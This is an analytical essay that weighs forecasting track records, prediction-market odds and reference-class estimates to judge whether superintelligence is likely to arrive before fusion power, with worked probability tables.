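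On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist with fifty years in the field, made a longer list of predictions about driverless cars, AI and human spaceflight. He grades them every New Year and plans to continue until 2050. Many readers thought the list was very pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) finds that the list held up well but was "a little too optimistic". His grades call for some caution because he is marking his own work, but the original text and dates are public.

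Driverless taxis exist, and Brooks considers Waymo the clear leader in the United States. Cruise, an earlier leader, stopped operating in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and General Motors closed it the following year. Brooks doubts that even Waymo's cars are as independent as they look. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Some cars sent requests for a human to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks counts his prediction as neither right nor wrong when a technology seems to have arrived but still relies on people behind the scenes.

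He has also missed things. He correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would come no earlier than 2023, but he didn't foresee that it would be large language models. He also didn't foresee the success of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his list and 582 times eight years later. Use of a physical technology can grow very fast once it works. Starship, SpaceX's next rocket, had still not reached orbit by then, so even his cautious forecasts for it were too early.

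Brooks thinks people go wrong because they expect research ideas, hype, large-scale use and economic change to all move at the same speed. His newer predictions run to 2036, and one is that robot hands will still be "pathetic" compared with human ones.

### What came early and what came late

Researchers' forecasts from 2016 have erred in both directions. AI Impacts' first survey, conducted that year, asked when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared the expected dates with what had happened. Researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, but it could do so in 2021. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could at the time of the comparison.

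The 2023 survey got the order of some tasks wrong as well as the dates. Researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 2040, prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 2045 and solve a Millennium problem in 2050. AI has now done both mathematical tasks, but nobody has shown a robot that can wire a new house.

Mathematics and programming suit AI because a computer can check the answers. A company can let a model try a problem millions of times and reward it when it succeeds. A robot learning to build houses learns much more slowly because it has to wait for each physical attempt, and its mistakes can cause damage such as fires.

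Revenue is a partial exception, since it is an economic measure that nearly everyone underestimated. But $100 billion a year is less than a tenth of a percent of the world economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he finds that there hasn't been one. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists expect but more useful only as fast as the sceptics expect. Revenue suggests that he somewhat underestimates their usefulness.

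In 1960, Simon predicted that the jobs people would keep longest would include manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving machines and dealing with customers face to face. He also included some kinds of problem solving, where AI has since done much better than he expected. His date for machines that could do any work was too early by at least 46 years, but he guessed better than the researchers surveyed in 2023 which work would be hardest to automate.

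## How likely is superintelligence to come first, given that record?

Forecasters who miss the dates of two technologies by decades can still be right about which comes first, though they are more likely to get the order wrong when the predicted dates are close together. RAND's panels expected fusion power in 1986 and the high-IQ machine in 1990, but the machine came first. So a bad record on dates weakens a forecast of the order only if the errors are larger for one technology than for the other.

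### Forecasts of the order itself

Manifold is a site where people bet on predictions, mostly with play money. In April 2025, its traders gave AGI a 56% chance of arriving before fusion reactors, 69% before a human walks on Mars, and 83% before room-temperature superconductors, materials that would carry electricity without loss and without cooling. They gave it a 33% chance of arriving before a human walks on the Moon again. NASA already had a funded programme for that landing, and funded programmes tend to be easier to predict.

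*Will we get AGI before we get fusion reactors?* requires a reactor to run continuously for 24 hours at engineering breakeven. SPARC could not qualify because it has no turbines. The AI only has to match humans at any intellectual task, so the same traders would presumably have given superintelligence less than 56%.

Only 76 people had traded on the question, and some of the related prices are inconsistent. Traders gave fusion reactors a 71% chance of arriving before 2040 but a 70% chance of arriving before 2041, when the chance for the later deadline should be at least as high. They also thought fusion reactors and a human on Mars were equally likely to come first. But Manifold's *Will we get fusion reactors before 2040?* gave a 51% chance of a human on Mars by that year, 20 points lower than for fusion. Together, the two 2040 prices imply roughly a 60% chance that fusion comes first, rather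 than 50%, so an ordering price on Manifold could easily be ten points off.

Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but that average can't include unresolved questions. Richard Borghesi, a finance researcher quoted in Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, thinks prediction markets can supplement expert judgement but not replace it. He finds them less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge.

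The most lopsided forecast of which technology will come first compares whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, with AGI. In 2026, 92 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 0.5% chance that mind uploading would happen first. The figure had been 1% in November 2025, according to a list beside a question by will_aldred (2024).

### Turning two dates into an order

Anyone who has a forecast for each of two dates can calculate the order. The first step is to divide the future into periods and give each technology a probability for each period. These figures are only an illustration:

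| | Before 2030 | 2030–34 | 2035–44 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 40% | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| Fusion at engineering breakeven | 5% | 25% | 35% | 35% |

This estimate assumes that neither technology affects the other. Superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving before 2030. If it does, there is a 95% chance that fusion comes in a later period and a 5% chance that fusion also comes before 2030, in which case each is equally likely to be first. The chance that superintelligence arrives before 2030 and comes first is therefore 40% × (95% + 2.5%), or 39%. The same calculation gives 16.5% for the second period, 7.9% for the third and 4.4% for the last. Together, these give superintelligence about a 68% chance of coming first.

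Splitting the ties evenly matters because both technologies arrive in the same period 21% of the time. If superintelligence came first in all of these ties, its chance of coming first overall would be 78%, and if it came first in none of them, 57%. Shorter periods would leave fewer ties, but the "later or never" category would still be a problem, since neither technology comes first if neither ever arrives.

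The same method shows what happens if the dates are too early. In this table, a late technology arrives one period later than in the original forecast:

| What turns out to be late | Chance that superintelligence comes first |
|---|---|
| Neither | 68% |
| Both | 70% |
| Only superintelligence | 50% |
| Only fusion | 81% |

If forecasters are too optimistic about both superintelligence and fusion, the errors nearly cancel. If they are too optimistic only about AI, the two are about equally likely to come first. The general finding that people expect inventions too early therefore gives little reason to doubt that superintelligence will come before fusion. The record of AI forecasts matters much more, and it is mixed. The founders of the field expected advances decades too early, while most forecasters since 2023 have expected them too late. Predicted dates for fusion have slipped for seventy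 years, which supports the last row. Giving all four rows equal weight puts the probability that superintelligence comes first at 67%, close to the starting estimate.

The same method works on the forecasts of Manifold's traders, who also gave odds for individual years. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* lists their odds for superintelligence in April 2025, which were 22% before 2030 and 60% before 2035. They gave fusion reactors 20% and 50%. A year-by-year calculation gives superintelligence a 54% chance of coming first, assuming each is equally likely to come first if both arrive after 2034.

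But a 20% chance looks far too high for a reactor running for a whole day at engineering breakeven before 2030. Of the leading projects, only Helion plans to have a plant on the grid by then, and it no longer promises full power. If we move that 20% to after 2034, the chance that superintelligence comes first rises from 54% to 69%.

As a second check, Metaculus' *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility come into* (2016) had a median of November 2041 in July 2025, with quartiles of May 2034 and September 2055. The 2026 forecast for the first general AI (AGI) has a median of November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. If the probability is spread evenly between these dates, AGI has about a 75% chance of coming before the fusion plant. The true figure could be anywhere from 66% to 83%, because a quarter of the probability for AGI falls after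 October 2036 and we don't know how that quarter is spread.

The 75% estimate is for AGI, so the chance for superintelligence is somewhat lower. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence to follow "weak" AGI after 28 months, but they give a 25% chance that the gap will be almost ten years or more.

The two forecasts have also moved in opposite directions. Metaculus's median date for fusion was December 2040 as of December 2024, and it slipped by eleven months over the next seven months or so. Its date for general AI moved earlier during 2026, from November 2030 to April 2030. A 65% to 80% chance that superintelligence comes before engineering breakeven therefore seems reasonable, with most of the doubt about AI rather than fusion.

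### Mature fusion and arrival at another star

The order depends much less on when superintelligence arrives if it is compared with mature fusion power. In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected fusion to supply 0.1% of the world's energy in July 2051, according to a list beside Mati_Roy's *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* (2020). That is the output of about twenty large plants, and a hundredth of the amount needed to supply a tenth of the world's energy. Prakash Sharma of the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie told Fortune (2025) that fusion might enter the grid within a decade but would not supply a notable share until around 2050 or later.

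Almost all the probability for mature fusion is therefore in the last period, "later or never". Superintelligence would come first in nearly every case where it arrives before 2045, and in many where it arrives later. Delaying superintelligence by one period moves some of its probability past 2045, but doesn't make the odds about even, as it does for engineering breakeven. To expect mature fusion first, a sceptic would have to argue that superintelligence will take most of the century or never come.

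Superintelligence might be delayed for most of the century and still come before a probe reaches another star, because a Starshot probe would not arrive before about 2076 even on Philip Lubin's earliest date. The chance that a probe arrives first is little more than the chance that superintelligence is impossible, that people permanently decide against building it, or that it can't be built until the next century.

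### Is superintelligence the new fusion?

Some sceptics think the history of fusion is a warning about AI. Donovan (2025) makes this case in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* He is a longtime supporter of fusion who worked on science policy in the White House, and he recognises from fusion the promises that a revolution is imminent and that utopia is one round of investment away. In his view, hype pulls money towards quick wins and away from the hard engineering. He thinks superintelligence is worse than fusion in one way, because fusion researchers know what they are aiming for, while it isn't clear how anyone would measure a superintelligence.

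World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) makes a similar comparison. Fusion engineers know they have to keep a plasma above 100 million degrees for long periods but lack the materials and tools to do it, while computer scientists can't agree on what AGI is.

The vague definition of superintelligence is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces that it has arrived, and it would make a bet on the order hard to settle. But it is little help in predicting the date. A vague target can turn out to be easier or harder than people expected, and a system that proves theorems, runs companies and designs drugs better than any human would satisfy most definitions at once. Part of Donovan's case is also out of date. In December 2025 he described the models as "fancy predictive text models that are bad at math", and within a year an Anthropic mathematician had used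 Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The forum essay *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion* makes the argument more formally by describing fusion and AGI without naming them. According to the essay, scientists fully understand the physical laws behind fusion, agree that an existing blueprint will work, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. It describes AGI as a field where nobody agrees on the underlying rules, most experts think that existing designs won't work at any scale, and the largest projects cost tens of millions. Given only these descriptions, most people would guess that fusion will arrive sooner.

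One reader objected that the essay compares the cost of ITER, a project lasting decades, with the cost of training a single AI model. The fair comparison is with everything AI researchers spend on chips over the same decades. Another cited a railway with rails three metres apart that Hitler planned in the late 1930s and 1940s. It was never built, even though it needed no dramatic new technology, while people did land on the Moon and now carry smartphones. A third noted that uncontrolled fusion has existed since the hydrogen bomb, and that only controlled fusion is hard. This reader thought AGI might be more like the bomb, because it would need no delicate balance to keep working once built.

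The author replied to one critic that physicists understand fusion in detail and that it is still at least 15 years away. This reply weakens the essay's conclusion. Because engineers understand fusion, they know that it is possible and how much work remains, including the tritium blanket, the materials tests and the plant itself, so they can rule out a very early date. Nobody can list the remaining work for AGI, so its forecast should put more probability on both early and late dates. Since fusion can't arrive for a decade, this wider spread gives AGI a fair chance of coming first even if its median date is later.

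### How AI differs from fusion

Software developers can try new ideas far more often than reactor builders can. *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (Heninger, 2025) describes Polaris as Helion's seventh-generation machine, and the company has been working on fusion for more than a decade. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. The four models were not independent designs, and the largest training runs take months, but an AI company still learns from many more attempts. A commenter on Heninger's essay adds that AI can help build better AI, while a working fusion plant would do little to help design the next one, because the energy to build a plant can come from any source.

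AI and fusion are also funded very differently. About 30 fusion start-ups had raised about $9 billion by May 2026, a third of it by Commonwealth, according to *Nuclear Fusion Power*. The industry association's survey puts the total higher, at $14.24 billion over six years. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about seven times that much per year by July 2026. Money isn't independent evidence that a technology is close, since investors can be wrong and fusion investors often have been. But AI companies already earn revenue from unfinished versions of what they are trying to build, while a fusion company depends on investors until its whole plant works.

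Andrew Holland, who heads the Fusion Industry Association, says in *Betting on Fusion* that he is confident several technologies will prove themselves within a decade because there are "enough shots on goal", meaning enough companies trying. If 30 companies each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 79%. But the companies share many problems, such as breeding tritium and protecting the machine from neutrons, so they could all fail together. So could the leading AI companies, because they train similar models on similar chips, and a limit that stopped one would probably stop the others.

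Progress is measured in both AI and fusion, though supporters of early AI dates also cite measurement as a point in AI's favor. Fusion's measure is better in one way, because engineers can use Q to see how far they are from breakeven, while no AI benchmark measures the distance to superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because models reach the top of the scale. More importantly, AI's measurements have improved faster. The best AI scores rise every few months, while the Joint European Torus still holds the record Q for a magnetic machine, which it set in 1997.

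Fusion may be about to speed up as well. Heninger, who used to work on fusion, thinks a superconducting tape developed in 2018 changed its prospects. Magnets made from the tape can be about twice as strong as ITER's. This cuts a reactor's volume and cost roughly eightfold, which has put first-generation machines within reach of private investors. If SPARC performs as planned, fusion's slow progress since 1997 will be a poor guide to its next decade. The differences in pace and money still make "AI is the new fusion" a weak argument about which will come first, though none of this settles how soon superintelligence will arrive.

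### Which past cases should count?

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how often something happens. Superintelligence belongs to several classes with very different records. The AI founders' forecasts of human-level machines within a generation all failed. By Gordon's generous count, 13 of the 19 developments that RAND's science panel expected by 2000 happened. Since 2023, AI's abilities have mostly improved faster than forecasters expected. A forecaster can make superintelligence look unlikely or overdue by choosing one class and ignoring the rest, and there is no rule for deciding which class is correct.

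Confident denials don't have a good record either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who gave transformative AGI less than a 1% chance by 2043, open their paper by recalling the experts who dismissed flight and spaceflight. A person who can't imagine a route to a technology may have missed one. They add that an optimist who sees a clear route may likewise have missed an obstacle.

Tom Davidson made the most careful attempt to estimate the chance of AGI from reference classes, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that it had not yet produced AGI. He then asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

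He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the Sun will rise tomorrow. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance over the next 16. But it would also have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year, which is absurd.

Davidson therefore chose a more plausible starting chance by looking at other ambitious technologies that scientists were seriously trying to build. He favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. In one version of his method, the chance for the next year is

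1 / (X + n)

where 1/X is the chance in the first year and n is the number of years without success. With X at 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and AGI has a 4% chance by 2036. That small drop is worth noticing. If people should have expected AGI to take centuries, its absence so far is weak evidence that it is still far away.

The answer changes if a "trial" is something other than a year. When Davidson counted growth in the computing power used for AI, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 15%. It reached 28% with a high starting chance and a start date of 2000. His overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. All these figures leave out evidence about what AI systems can do.

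Fusion fits Davidson's class of ambitious scientific projects at least as well as AGI does. Governments began serious research on controlled fusion in the early 1950s, so with X at 300, fusion's chance of arriving next year would be about 1 in 375 and AGI's about 1 in 370. On this kind of record alone, either is about equally likely to come first. If we count effort instead of years, AGI is probably more likely to come first, because the computing power used for AI has grown so quickly.

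Davidson's central estimate also included an initial 10% probability that AGI is impossible. That probability matters more than the year-by-year chances for whether AGI comes before a starship, because if AGI is impossible, the starship comes first as long as one is eventually built.

### Adding new evidence to a poor record

A bad record should lower the starting probability that a forecast is right, and specific evidence can then raise it. Suppose that experts who expect a transformative technology within a few years are right one time in ten, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that new evidence is eight times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. Multiplying the odds by eight gives 8 to 9, a probability of 47%.

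Both inputs are guesses, so it helps to vary them:

| How often such forecasts come true | Evidence 3 times as likely if right | 8 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 30% | 51% |
| 10% | 25% | 47% | 69% |
| 25% | 50% | 73% | 87% |

A person can take the poor record of technology forecasts seriously and still think superintelligence by 2030 is more likely than not, if the evidence is strong enough. But people often overestimate the strength of evidence because they tend to consider only how well it fits their forecast. Its strength also depends on how likely the same evidence would be if the forecast were wrong. In the early 1980s, expert systems saved companies money even though human-level AI was still decades away. Similarly, physicists could have achieved ignition at NIF in 2022 just as easily if fusion power were forty years away as if it were fifteen.

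By this standard, the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is stronger than the evidence from its mathematical results. It is easy to imagine AI mastering mathematics but taking decades to match people at managing a company, and harder to imagine it doubling the pace of AI research, continuing to increase it, and then making no progress for twenty years. Sarma and colleagues think people with long timelines will need to revise their assumptions if AI systems come to substantially automate more than half of AI research.

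Combining several pieces of evidence can also exaggerate their strength. If two findings are each four times as likely when a forecast is right as when it is wrong, together they multiply its odds by sixteen only if they are independent. METR's measurements and Anthropic's surveys of its own staff partly cover the same models in the same months, so together they should count for less. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this agreement as a stronger signal than any one method gives. It is somewhat stronger, but the methods also share evidence, because the people behind all three saw the same new AI models come out. Sarma and colleagues also warn that no forecast of AGI has yet resolved, so nobody knows which of these methods works.

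In the illustration, superintelligence had a 40% chance of arriving before 2030. If a reader puts that chance at 25% and moves the other 15 points to "later or never", the chance that superintelligence comes before engineering breakeven falls from 68% to 56%. If the reader puts it at 55% and takes the extra points from "later or never", the chance rises to 80%. So in this example, superintelligence is still more likely to come first even after a large disagreement about the evidence, though only slightly more likely in the 56% case.

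### Could one technology speed up or delay the other?

The calculations so far treat the two technologies as independent, but they aren't. Superintelligence could speed up the arrival of fusion only after arriving first itself, but weaker AI could change the order by helping engineers control plasmas or design magnets. Fusion might then arrive earlier, while some other problem still delays superintelligence.

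An electricity shortage would affect the order in the same direction. On a Metaculus page from March 2026, forecasters listed delays to grid connections and permits, along with export controls on chips, among the factors that could slow weakly general AI. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, which stood at 29% in April 2026, one trader cited limits on energy and computing power as a reason superintelligence might come several years after AGI. Fusion couldn't relieve a shortage in the late 2020s because no plant will be ready, so AI companies would have to rely on existing sources such as gas and solar.

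A one-in-four chance of a shortage that delayed superintelligence by one period, but not fusion, would lower the 68% to about 63%. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could have a similar effect. A worldwide depression would probably delay both technologies and leave their order much the same.

Traders' views on these links are hard to infer from market prices. In October 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will AGI, net positive nuclear fusion, and practical quantum computers be realized* gave a 30% chance of all three arriving by the end of 2039. One commenter wondered whether the price implied that the technologies would help each other, and another thought AGI should greatly speed up the other two. Six months earlier, traders had given AGI an 80% chance and fusion a 71% chance by the same date. If all three were independent, AGI and fusion would have a 57% chance of both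 arriving, and the 30% price would imply a 53% chance for quantum computers. That seems plausible, so the price doesn't suggest that traders expected the technologies to arrive together. But the market had only 21 traders, so the price isn't strong evidence that they didn't expect this.

Belief in an early superintelligence could also delay fusion. Donovan complains that some enthusiasts want to put society's money into AI now and let AI solve problems such as climate change later. If governments and investors did this, they would spend less on reactors, and fusion would arrive later even if superintelligence never did. There is little sign of this so far, since investors are still putting billions of dollars a year into fusion companies.
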